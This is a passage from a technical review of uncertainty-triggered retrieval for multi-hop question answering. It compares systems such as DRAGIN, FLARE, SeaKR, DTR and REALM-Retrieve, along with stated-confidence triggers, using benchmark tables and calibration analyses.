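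DRAGIN's exact threshold seems to matter little. Exact match on HotpotQA varied only from 29.3% to 30.4% for thresholds between 0.3 and 1.0. This is convenient for users, but it leaves open whether the score precisely detects when the model lacks a fact. Its AUROC of 0.49 in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' test on MuSiQue, close to chance, suggests that it may not. The same question applies to SeaKR, which uses hidden states as its trigger.

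DRAGIN also needs attention weights, which closed services do not provide. Even a well-timed search can fail to help. For a question about the fight song of a university in Lawrence, Kansas, DRAGIN retrieved a relevant passage on the University of Kansas along with two irrelevant ones, but the 7-billion-parameter model did not use the relevant passage.

### Newer models and earlier searches

The models and search setup, as well as the method itself, probably contributed to FLARE's poor results in Su and colleagues' tests. In *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang and Pei (2026) ran both methods with Llama 3.1 8B and used the same Wikipedia collection and search program for every system.

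| | HotpotQA, exact match | 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match | Searches per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 32.8% | 26.2% | 0 |
| FLARE | 65.9% | 63.8% | 71 |
| DRAGIN | 67.3% | 65.7% | 64 |
| Standard retrieval | 69.2% | 65.4% | 86 |

With a better model and search program, FLARE doubled the accuracy of the model without search, and only a few points separated the three systems that searched. Having documents at all mattered much more than the choice of trigger.

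All these systems stop writing while they search. Zhang and Pei try to avoid this pause by predicting uncertainty before it appears. A small network uses the model's hidden states, attention and token probabilities to estimate whether token entropy will exceed 2.5 within the next ten tokens. If so, a search starts in the background while the model continues writing. The network predicted these rises with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.66 when current entropy was used as the predictor. Both figures measure how well high entropy was predicted, not errors.

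Searching early reduced the average time per answer from 9.2 to 5.2 seconds compared with standard retrieval, while exact match on HotpotQA fell by only half a point. Questions with a bridge entity made up 70% of the dataset but about 81% of the additional errors. The second search for these questions depends on the result of the first hop, and the system may have to write the query before the model has reached that result.

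### Deciding once per question

Decide Then Retrieve (DTR) decides once, before any retrieval, whether to search. The model first answers from memory, and Chen and colleagues use the logarithm of the answer's perplexity as the uncertainty signal. If this value is below a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it searches. Their thresholds are strict. At 0.001, the model skips the search only if its answer's tokens have an average probability of at least 99.9%. On HotpotQA, this threshold triggered a search for 88% of questions with Qwen2.5 7B and 84% with Qwen2.5 72B. Raising it to 0.01 lowered these shares to 81% and 73%.

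Deciding once whether to search takes less computation than checking every sentence, but the score does not show which hop is doubtful. The search also happens before the model has used any documents to identify a bridge entity. DTR partly compensates by searching twice, once with the question and once with a short passage that the model writes from memory. That passage may name the bridge entity, correctly or not. DTR collects five documents from each search and keeps the three that best match the question and the passage together.

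The table shows exact match on all 7,405 HotpotQA questions in the test, with the trigger and the double search added separately. The trigger uses the 0.001 threshold.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 18.7% | 25.3% |
| Always search, with the question only | 36.2% | 39.5% |
| Search when uncertain, with the question only | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| Always search, with both queries | 37.3% | 40.5% |
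| Search when uncertain, with both queries (full DTR) | 36.5% | 40.7% |

The trigger lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.7 points with either kind of search, and raised the larger model's by 0.5 points with one kind and 0.1 with the other. The second query added between 0.7 and 1.1 points. On multi-hop questions, DTR's small advantage over ordinary retrieval therefore comes mostly from better searching, while the trigger avoids some searches with little loss of accuracy.

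The trigger was more useful on TriviaQA, whose questions usually need only one fact. It raised the larger model's accuracy there from 64.6% to 66.2% while searching for 71% of questions. That model could answer 62.5% of the TriviaQA questions from memory, compared with 25.3% on HotpotQA. A trigger helps more when the model knows many of the answers, because it can skip the search on those questions.

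Chen and colleagues also asked models to judge whether a question needed documents. Qwen2.5 7B judged that only 0.5% of HotpotQA questions did, although it answered fewer than a fifth correctly from memory. Measuring uncertainty from the model's probabilities avoided this failure. The 72-billion-parameter version chose to search on 89% of the questions.

### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models make sentence-by-sentence triggers less practical. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning in which they check their work, backtrack and change strategy. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) puts the length of these chains at 12,000 to 25,000 tokens. A doubtful sentence in such a chain may be an idea the model is about to reject. Some of these models are also available only as services that return finished text without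 token probabilities.

REALM-Retrieve, a system by Guo and colleagues, makes its decisions between larger steps. A small classifier marks where one inference in the reasoning ends and the next begins, using clues such as "therefore", changes of topic and line breaks. Guo and colleagues trained it on 2,847 DeepSeek-R1 responses in which people had marked the boundaries. The average step was 127 tokens long, compared with 23 for a sentence. The classifier's F1 was 94 on questions like those in its training set and 91 to 93 on the three multi-hop datasets, although the tests on those datasets used only 15 responses each.

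At the end of each step, REALM-Retrieve combines three numbers:

score = 0.40 × stated uncertainty + 0.35 × entity score + 0.25 × disagreement

- **Stated uncertainty** comes from interrupting the model and asking it to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that its current conclusion is factually correct.
- **The entity score** measures how well the document collection covers the names in the step. The system searches for each name and computes an entropy from the relevance scores of the results. It is high when the collection has few documents on a name or when the name is ambiguous.
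- **Disagreement** comes from sampling three continuations of the reasoning and comparing them. To save time, the system does this only at steps that wording such as "therefore" marks as important.

The entity score measures the document collection, not the model. It would be the same for a model that could answer any question about Gianni Versace and one whose training data never included his name. It can also lead to the wrong decision about whether to search, because a search is less likely to succeed when the collection contains little about a name.

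A second small network, the policy, uses the combined score, the question, the current step and the history of earlier searches to estimate whether to search. If its output exceeds 0.65, the system pauses the model, adds the retrieved evidence after the completed step, and has the model continue. Guo and colleagues trained the policy by trial and error on 19,938 questions. The reward was the F1 of the final answer minus penalties for the number of searches and the time they took. They trained another network alongside it to write the search queries.

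One of their examples asks for the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall came down. The model recalled the year, 1989, with a stated uncertainty of 0.31, and the system did not search. When the model named *Driving Miss Daisy* as the winner, the stated uncertainty was 0.68 and the entity score was 0.81, so the system searched. A second search found the director. A system that searched after every sentence made four searches on the same question, including some for facts the model already knew.

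Guo and colleagues tested REALM-Retrieve with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They compared it with IRCoT, which searches after every sentence, and Search-R1, which trains a model with reinforcement learning to issue its own searches. Each cell gives the F1 score and, in brackets, the average number of searches per question.

| | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
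| No search | 48.7 (0) | 51.2 (0) | 47.3 (0) |
| One search with the question | 59.4 (1) | 62.8 (1) | 60.1 (1) |
| FLARE | 62.3 (2.8) | 65.4 (3.2) | 63.7 (2.9) |
| IRCoT | 65.4 (3.4) | 67.9 (4.1) | 66.2 (3.8) |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 (2.4) | 69.2 (2.7) | 67.4 (2.5) |
| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 (1.8) | 71.8 (1.9) | 69.7 (1.7) |

On MuSiQue, REALM-Retrieve's advantage over IRCoT grew with the number of hops, from 3.2 points on two-hop questions to 5.8 on three-hop and 8.4 on four-hop questions. Some of its advantage over FLARE and IRCoT may come from training, which neither had. The advantage does not depend entirely on training with MuSiQue, however, because a policy trained on HotpotQA still reached 68.9 on MuSiQue.

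The number of searches is harder to interpret because the published figures are inconsistent. REALM-Retrieve's responses averaged 9,489 tokens on MuSiQue, or about 75 steps of 127 tokens, but the responses used to test the classifier had fewer than nine steps. Another baseline, which supposedly searched at every step, made only 4.2 searches per question. The systems that search at fixed intervals may have had a limit that Guo and colleagues do not describe, and the savings could be different without it.

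They also removed parts of REALM-Retrieve one at a time on MuSiQue.

| | F1 | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.2 | 1.8 |
| Without disagreement | 70.3 | 1.8 |
| Without learned queries | 69.4 | 1.8 |
| Without the entity score | 69.1 | 1.9 |
| Fixed threshold instead of a learned one | 68.9 | 2.4 |
| Without stated uncertainty | 68.4 | 2.1 |
| Random score instead of the three-part score | 62.7 | 1.8 |

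Replacing the score with a random number lowered performance by 8.5 points at the same number of searches, so the timing of searches matters. Stated uncertainty accounts for 2.8 points of that loss, the most of any component, followed by the entity score at 2.1. The experiment never removed both of the model's own signals together, so it does not show how well the system would work with the entity score alone.

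The uncertainty score cannot prevent every failure. Of 847 questions the system got wrong, 43% failed because the document collection lacked the necessary information, 31% because a search interrupted the model's exploration and led it to settle on an idea too early, and 26% because of bad queries. Dey and colleagues propose reasoning for longer when knowledge conflicts and searching only when it is missing, which might avoid some of the interruptions.

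Some services do not allow a user to interrupt the model and ask for its confidence. For these, Guo and colleagues trained a network to estimate that confidence from the text, using features such as the number of hedging words like "probably" and "maybe". The estimate predicted whether the next step would revise or question the current one with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the confidence that open models stated. With OpenAI's o1, the whole system reached 68.9 F1 on MuSiQue, 2.3 points lower than with DeepSeek-R1, though some of that gap may come from differences between the models themselves.

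### Stated confidence on closed models

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested stated confidence as the only trigger for searching. The tests ran in July 2026 on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, all accessed through an intermediary service that did not provide usable token probabilities.

Each model gave a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system searched once with the original question and had the model answer again using up to five retrieved passages. Otherwise, it returned the provisional answer. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each model the best F1 on separate validation questions. It was 0.9 for Claude. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini it was 1.0, so the system searched unless the model reported complete certainty.

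The study used 500 questions from each of six datasets, including the three main multi-hop ones. Every model answered all 3,000 questions under three policies (never searching, always searching, and searching when confidence was low), for a total of 27,000 runs.

| | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 40.1 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 46.7 | 5.0 | 1,202 |
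| Search the same number of questions, chosen at random | 45.9 | 3.9 | 1,037 |
| Search when confidence is low | 48.3 | 4.0 | 1,540 |
| Best possible choice between never and always | 52.3 | 4.0 | 1,055 |

Using the model's confidence to decide whether to search reduced the number of passages by 20.4% compared with always searching, but increased the number of tokens by 28.2% because most questions required two calls to the model. It therefore saves money only where searches are expensive compared with running the model.

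GPT-5.5's confidence was far too high, averaging 0.85 when only 36% of its answers exactly matched the reference. Strict matching exaggerates the gap because it rejects some correct answers. When deciding whether to search, it matters more whether low confidence identifies the questions on which a search will help. Sah and colleagues found that it does so weakly, with an AUROC of 0.628. Searching improved the answers to about 35% of questions, so a better signal could help.

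The multi-hop results show how often each model searched under the confidence policy. The middle columns give F1.

| | Never search | Always search | Search when confidence is low | Share of questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.5 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 99.8% |
| HotpotQA, Gemini | 54.9 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 58.4% |
| HotpotQA, Claude | 32.0 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 82.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5.5 | 62.2 | 65.1 | 66.6 | 100% |
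| 2WikiMultihopQA, Gemini | 53.0 | 50.5 | 55.2 | 84.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Claude | 32.0 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 94.8% |
| MuSiQue, GPT-5.5 | 35.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 | 96.8% |
| MuSiQue, Gemini | 25.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 84.8% |
| MuSiQue, Claude | 12.9 | 21.2 | 22.8 | 91.8% |

The confidence policy had the highest F1 in all nine rows, but none of its gains over always searching was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Across all six datasets, only 3 of 18 differences were significant, and one of those favoured always searching.

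GPT-5.5's results also cast doubt on how much of the gain comes from choosing when to search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it searched for every question under both policies, yet scored 1.5 points higher under the confidence policy. Across the six datasets, it searched for 98.5% of questions and scored an average of 1.6 points higher than with always searching, which is the same as the average gain for all three models. Almost all of GPT-5.5's gain must come from something else, such as random variation between runs or differences in the prompts. If the same effect raised the other models' scores, the advantage of confidence over random selection would be closer to 0.8 points than to the published 2.4.

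The Gemini results are better evidence that choosing when to search can help, because Gemini skipped more searches. On HotpotQA, it skipped 42% of searches and still scored slightly higher than when it always searched. It also scored 4.2 points higher than when the same number of searches went to randomly chosen questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Gemini's answers were worse when it always searched than when it never did. The search there used only the original question, and a better trigger would not have added the bridge entity's name to the query.

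## Do these methods recognise what the model does not know?

A search system can answer more questions correctly even if its uncertainty signal does not identify the questions the model would get wrong. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore measured answer accuracy separately from how well the signal identifies those questions. They tested 35 methods with Llama 3.1 8B: 27 uncertainty measures and eight complete systems. The systems include FLARE and DRAGIN, which search when token probabilities indicate uncertainty, SeaKR, which compares hidden states, and three versions of Rowen. Each method was tested on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Three are the multi-hop datasets, and the questions in the other three mostly need one fact.

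To label self-knowledge, they had the model answer each question without documents. A question counted as known if the model's answer contained the reference answer, and as unknown otherwise. This rule is lenient, but that made little difference to the labels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, 31.8% of the unaided answers contained the reference answer and 30.2% matched it exactly. Each method gave every question a score, and AUROC measures how well that score ranks unknown questions above known ones.

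| AUROC | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | TriviaQA (single-hop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| SAR | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| FLARE | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| DRAGIN | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| SeaKR | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Rowen, comparing languages | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Averaging the token entropies of a single answer worked better on multi-hop questions than any system in the table. With 500 questions, the standard error of these figures is roughly 0.025 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.04 on MuSiQue, where the model got few questions right. DRAGIN's results on the multi-hop datasets are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and so are FLARE's on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Adaptive-RAG, which classifies the question before the model answers and uses no uncertainty signal, was the only complete system clearly above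 chance on all three multi-hop datasets (0.71, 0.62 and 0.64).

SeaKR had the highest AUROC in the table on TriviaQA and the lowest, 0.37, on 2WikiMultihopQA. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that hidden states may contain little information about whether the model can answer a complex question. That would explain an AUROC of 0.50, but an AUROC of 0.37 means that SeaKR's uncertainty score tended to be higher on questions the model could answer. Comparison questions may be part of the reason, because a model choosing between two films can pick the right one even if the dates it recalls differ from draft to draft.

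### Better answers without better detection

For each dataset, the next table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference and the average number of searches and language model calls per question. IRCoT searches after every sentence and uses no uncertainty signal. The system based on mean token entropy searches at most once, using the original question.

| Right answers (%) / searches / model calls | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
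|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 31.8 / 0 / 1.0 | 28.6 / 0 / 1.0 | 10.6 / 0 / 1.0 |
| Always search once | 37.4 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 41.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 10.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| IRCoT | 45.4 / 4.4 / 4.4 | 43.8 / 3.5 / 3.5 | 13.8 / 4.1 / 4.1 |
| FLARE | 42.4 / 2.9 / 3.9 | 37.2 / 4.1 / 5.1 | 9.0 / 3.1 / 4.1 |
| DRAGIN | 45.6 / 2.9 / 5.8 | 43.0 / 2.6 / 5.1 | 13.4 / 3.2 / 6.3 |
| SeaKR | 39.8 / 2.4 / 12.3 | 42.4 / 1.8 / 9.9 | 11.8 / 2.4 / 12.3 |
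| Mean token entropy | 37.8 / 0.9 / 1.9 | 41.0 / 1.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 1.0 / 2.0 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, DRAGIN's accuracy was 8.2 points higher than that of a single search, although its uncertainty signal had an AUROC below 0.5. IRCoT, which uses no such signal, did about equally well. Both systems probably improved on a single search because they search several times and write later queries after the model has named a bridge entity. DRAGIN made 23% to 33% fewer searches than IRCoT but more calls to the model. Skipping the same share of IRCoT's searches at random might have worked equally well, but the study did not test this.

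A trigger also looks more accurate when the model often cannot answer from memory. Llama could not answer 68% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions this way, so about 68% of searches triggered at random would be for questions it could not answer.

Mean token entropy shows the opposite pattern. Its detection is better, but its answers are worse because its system could search only once. Comparing the accuracy of complete systems therefore reveals little about their signals. Across methods, the correlation between answer accuracy and AUROC was −0.02 once differences between datasets were removed. The 27 uncertainty measures all used the same search, so differences in their accuracy depend more on the signal. Among these measures, the correlation between the rankings by answer accuracy and by AUROC was 0.65.

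Entropy also takes little compute. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed all 27 measures in under an hour on one graphics processor, while SeaKR took about 6 hours and IRCoT took 36. However, the study's counts of model calls understate the compute used by methods that sample several answers. For lexical similarity, the count equals one plus the number of searches, so it evidently leaves out the extra samples.

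### Almost always "unknown"

Moskvoretskii and colleagues turned each uncertainty measure into a trigger by fitting several small classifiers, from a plain threshold to a small neural network, to its scores on training questions. The published results use whichever classifier gave the best answers. The classifier labelled each test question as known or unknown, and the system ran a search for each question labelled unknown.

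Overconfidence here means that a method labels a question as known but the model cannot answer it, and underconfidence means that it labels a question as unknown but the model can. For the complete systems, the published figures for overconfidence and underconfidence add up to the total error rate, so they are evidently percentages of all questions.

| Overconfident / underconfident (%) | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
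|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN and SeaKR | 0 / 32 | 0 / 29 | 0 / 11 | 0 / 64 |
| Rowen, comparing languages | 68 / 0 | 71 / 0 | 89 / 0 | 36 / 0 |
| FLARE | 43 / 6 | 53 / 5 | 34 / 6 | 18 / 24 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0 / 29 | 0 / 23 | 0 / 10 | 17 / 7 |

The underconfidence of DRAGIN and SeaKR equals the share of questions the model could answer, which means they labelled every question as unknown. Rowen labelled every question as known. FLARE's 53% on HotpotQA is hard to reconcile with its average of 4.1 searches per question, unless a minority of questions triggered very many searches.

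Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty measures balance the two errors best. That is true on TriviaQA, but on the multi-hop datasets these measures also labelled nearly every question as unknown. With mean token entropy, the system ran a search for 93% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions, 99% of HotpotQA questions and all MuSiQue questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it got only two more of the 500 questions right than a system that always searched.

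The signal was more useful on TriviaQA, where the model could answer 63.6% of questions from memory. Searching for every question lowered accuracy to 61.0%, while searching only for the 30% of questions flagged by mean token entropy raised it to 65.0%. A signal with an AUROC of about 0.7 can therefore improve a search system if the model often knows the answer and retrieved documents sometimes lead it to a wrong one. Both conditions held to a lesser degree on the multi-hop datasets.

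### What a perfect signal could gain on MuSiQue

Llama answered 53 of the 500 MuSiQue questions correctly from memory and 50 after one search. DRAGIN labelled every question as unknown, which was right for the 447 (89.4%) that Llama did not answer correctly from memory.

A perfect signal would keep the 53 correct answers and search for the other 447. The search led to only 50 correct answers, so it could correct at most 50 of the wrong ones, for a total of 103, or 20.6%. If the model could already answer all 50 of those questions from memory, the search would correct none, and accuracy would be 10.6%, the same as never searching.

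The limit comes mainly from the search. Searching with only the original question rarely finds the passage for the last hop, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not combine the passages it does find. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) shows how much models can gain from better evidence. Chhikara gave three newer models up to three batches of passages that mixed the dataset's supporting passages with distractors. One of them, Mistral Small 4, also answered 10.6% of MuSiQue questions correctly from memory, but 54.9% after all three batches. In that setting, wrongly deciding not to search loses far more correct answers.

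### Is one label per question fair?

FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR decide whether to search at individual steps, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues judged them by whether the model could answer the whole question. A correct decision about a step can therefore be scored as wrong. If the model guesses the right answer without knowing who founded Versus, a justified search for the founder counts as a false alarm. If the model knows every fact but combines them wrongly, the question is labelled unknown although no search was necessary.

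Another mismatch arises after the first search, because the label describes what the model can do without documents, while these systems compute their later signals after the model has read some. If the first search supplies the founder's name, low uncertainty at the next step is appropriate, even though the model would have failed without the search.

These objections are reasonable and may explain part of SeaKR's fall from 0.78 on TriviaQA to 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA. They do not explain DRAGIN's results, because its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.58 on the three single-hop datasets, where one label per question is much fairer; FLARE's was 0.57 to 0.59. A better test would label each step separately, which is possible with MuSiQue because it includes the correct answer to every hop.

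Even a perfect label for each step would not show whether a search will help. In Chhikara's experiments, revealing one more batch of passages corrected a wrong answer 17.7% of the time and made a right one wrong 3.6% of the time.

### Other comparisons of triggers

Dhole (2025), in *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?*, tested several uncertainty measures inside one search system on 2WikiMultihopQA, using davinci-002, an old version of GPT-3. As in FLARE, the model drafted its next sentence without new documents. The system then sampled several responses and searched if they differed by more than a threshold. The model wrote the search query as a sub-question asking for the missing fact.

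After a pilot with 25 questions, Dhole ran two of the measures on 75 questions, three times each. One was eccentricity, which places the responses in a space by similarity and measures their distance from the centre. The other was based on the share of words that pairs of responses had in common.

| | Searches per question | F1, average | F1, lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 4.6 | 58.1 | 57.1 to 59.4 |
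| Eccentricity | 2.2 | 56.1 | 52.5 to 59.4 |
| Shared words | 1.9 | 52.4 | 50.8 to 53.8 |

On the larger set, Eccentricity cut searches by about half and lowered F1 by two points, which is less than the variation between its own runs. It had a higher F1 than always searching with sub-questions only in the pilot, at 60.5 compared with 53.8. Counting distinct meanings did worst in the pilot, at 41.1. With so few questions, these results establish only that the system could skip many searches without a large loss. Dhole did not compare the triggers with skipping searches at random, so the experiment does not show that the signals are better than chance at identifying unnecessary searches. Sampling the extra responses also takes more computation than a simple keyword search, and Dhole notes that always searching may be preferable when searches take little computation.

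*DioR* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that a better detector leads to better answers. Its search system uses a small neural network, trained on Wikipedia text, to flag tokens that are likely to be hallucinations. Replacing this network with a rule that searches whenever a token's probability falls below 0.5 lowered Llama 2 7B's exact match from 26.6% to 23.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 27.4% to 22.3% on HotpotQA. However, the network also removes flagged tokens from the search query, so part of the loss may come from worse queries.

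### Moving a threshold to new questions

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a trigger used in practice usually does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted their classifiers on one dataset, tested them on each of the others, and compared the results with those of classifiers fitted and tested on the same dataset. The table gives the average relative change in the number of correct answers.

| | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
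|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | +0.7% | −1.8% | +7.2% | −3.9% |
| Maximum token entropy | −0.4% | −3.0% | +6.4% | −4.8% |
| Graph-Laplacian score | −2.3% | −3.3% | +2.4% | −3.4% |

The gain on MuSiQue probably comes from searching less, and is not a sign of better detection. The classifiers fitted on MuSiQue searched for nearly every question, so those fitted on other datasets probably searched less. This helps slightly because the model does a little better on MuSiQue from memory than after one search.

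Using a threshold from a different dataset lowered answer accuracy only slightly. Accuracy in classifying questions as known or unknown fell more, sharply for some pairs of datasets, and did not improve for any pair. The number of searches changed most, usually increasing. A threshold from the wrong dataset may therefore do little harm to the answers but undo most of the reduction in searches that justified using a trigger.

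Even a threshold chosen on the same dataset can miss its error target. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that declines to answer when the search results look weak. The researchers split MuSiQue questions at random 2,000 times, choosing a threshold on one part and testing it on the other. With a target of at most 25% errors among the answers given, the simplest rule missed the target in 61% of the splits. A more cautious rule missed it in only 7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 68% to 42%. The system used document relevance scores rather than the model's own uncertainty, but sampling error affects any threshold chosen this way.

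One remedy is to calibrate the signal before applying a threshold, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being right. Chhikara tested this with models' stated confidence. Each model answered if its confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise received another batch of passages, up to three batches. Mistral Small 4 was so overconfident that it answered 99.7% of MuSiQue questions, after receiving an average of 0.26 batches, and got only 16% of those answers right.

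Chhikara then used a separate set of questions, answered without documents, to map each level of stated confidence to the share of answers that were right. With the same threshold, Mistral answered only 7.3% of the questions, and 45.5% of those answers were right, which was an improvement but still far below 70%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 36% of the questions and got 80% of those right.

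The correction stopped working as evidence accumulated. The table gives the expected calibration error for both datasets together, before and after correction.

| | No passages | One batch | Two batches | Three batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.442 → 0.025 | 0.274 → 0.181 | 0.273 → 0.167 | 0.154 → 0.230 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.277 → 0.025 | 0.122 → 0.095 | 0.127 → 0.086 | 0.061 → 0.080 |
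| Qwen3-235B | 0.255 → 0.020 | 0.220 → 0.055 | 0.210 → 0.070 | 0.128 → 0.146 |

The models were more accurate after reading all the passages, so their raw confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. A correction designed for models without documents then lowered their confidence too far. A system that searches between hops would need a different correction or threshold at each stage.

### Does calibration get worse with more hops?

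If models became more overconfident with every added hop, a threshold suited to two-hop questions would be too lenient for four-hop ones. Direct measurements of calibration error by number of hops are scarce, and most available figures measure something related. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, compare confidence methods on MuSiQue and divide their results by hop count. Overall, they find that stated confidence is often poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Putting a correct diagram of the sub-questions in the prompt helped little, but using the diagram to compute confidence worked better.

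That advantage shrank when a model itself drew the connections in the diagram, which gets harder as chains grow. Llama 3.1 70B recovered 78% of the links between sub-questions for two-hop questions but only 34% for four-hop questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 92% and 81%. Any score that combines confidence along the model's own chain is therefore based on a less reliable chain for questions with more hops.

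Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's confidence in a two-hop MuSiQue question is consistent with its confidence in each hop. They sampled 16 answers from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and used the share that agreed as its confidence. They reasoned that the model, when told the correct answer to the first hop, should be at least as confident about the second hop as about the whole question, but it was less confident 31% of the time. Its confidence in the whole question also differed by an average of 0.26 from the product of its confidences in the two hops.

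Some of these cases may be consistent. A model that is sure that Donatella Versace founded Versus and that she is alive will be confident that the founder has not died. If it is told that Gianni was the founder, it may be much less sure why he died. Its beliefs are consistent, but one of them is false. Stated confidence broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions, but mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%.

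Three other studies measure how confidence changes over longer chains:

- *Confidence in the right answer.* *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Five of nine models became less confident in the correct answer as the number of inferences grew, by up to 7 percentage points for each one. GPT-5.1 showed no significant loss. A drop is not necessarily a calibration error, since lower confidence is appropriate if the model also makes more mistakes.
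- *Calibration at each written step.* In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), the calibration error of token-probability confidence rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The comparison was with whether the model eventually succeeded, and a hop may take several written steps.
- *When a model stops searching.* Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, gave eleven models chemistry questions with one to four hops. They called a model overconfident if it stopped after fewer searches than there were hops, without enough evidence. Such answers were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% when the model stopped at a suitable point.

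Most of the models in the chemistry study became overconfident more often as the number of hops grew. GPT-5 had the steepest increase, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed low throughout. The definition of overconfidence accounts for some of this trend. Every model had to search at least once, so none could be overconfident on a one-hop question, and longer chains offer more chances to stop early. Differences between models at the same number of hops are better evidence than the trend.

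Giving a model documents may affect its calibration as much as the number of hops does. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.305 on HotpotQA when a model answered from memory and 0.075 when it had documents.

No published study appears to measure calibration by hop count for the strongest models available in December 2026. The most recent evidence from the three multi-hop datasets comes from Sah and colleagues, who tested stated confidence in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that two slightly older models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were worse calibrated on logic problems than on TriviaQA. On the logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 before it solved a problem to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, so writing out the reasoning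 made its confidence less informative.

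## Why can a model be confident and wrong partway through a chain?

A model computes each token's probability from the text before it, including its own earlier mistakes. The probability therefore measures how well the token fits that text, and a good fit is evidence of truth only if the text is right. In a multi-hop chain, a model can name a doubtful bridge entity and then continue with high confidence, because every later step is about the entity it named.

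Suppose a model names the right founder of Versus 60% of the time. Whichever founder it names, it gives its next statement about that person a probability of 0.95, and such statements are true 95% of the time. Out of 100 chains, 60 begin with Gianni Versace, and 57 of those are right at both hops. The other 40 begin with Donatella, and 38 of those state something true about her, such as that she is alive. The last step has a probability of 0.95 in all 100 chains, but only 57 chains are right throughout. If the model is overconfident about the second hop, even fewer chains are right.

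The probability of the whole chain is a product:

p(both hops) = p(first hop | question) × p(second hop | question, first hop)

A detector that uses only the last step's probability ignores the probability of the first step. Multiplying the two helps if the first step's probabilities show that the model was unsure. If the model gave Gianni 0.6 and Donatella 0.4, and the last step had a probability of 0.95 in both chains, the products are 0.57 and 0.38, so the wrong chain, through Donatella, gets the lower score. If the model had wrongly given Donatella 0.99, the wrong chain's product would also be high.

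Whether sampling reveals the model's doubt also depends on where the sampling starts. Ten answers sampled from the question alone would probably split between the two founders, showing that the model is unsure. But once the model has written "The founder of Versus was Donatella Versace", ten drafts of the next sentence would probably all be about her. SeaKR samples from this later point, so its score at each step is conditional on the earlier steps.

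A system that checks each step to decide whether to search may therefore have only one good chance to catch the error. If its threshold accepts a probability of 0.6, the next steps look safe. Even if a later step triggers a search, the query will probably include Donatella's name, and the system will find accurate passages about the wrong person.

### Does confidence fall when the error occurs?

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence drops at its first mistake. Four open models solved maths problems step by step. After each step, they stated their confidence that the step was right and their "on-track" confidence that everything so far was right. High confidence in a single step can be reasonable after an error, because the step may follow correctly from a wrong number. But the on-track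 confidence should fall at the error and stay low.

Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions, located the first wrong step in each attempt. A human check of 30 attempts confirmed its choice in 28. The analysis covers 2,017 attempts that contained an error, all on problems that the same model sometimes solved.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on-track confidence at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
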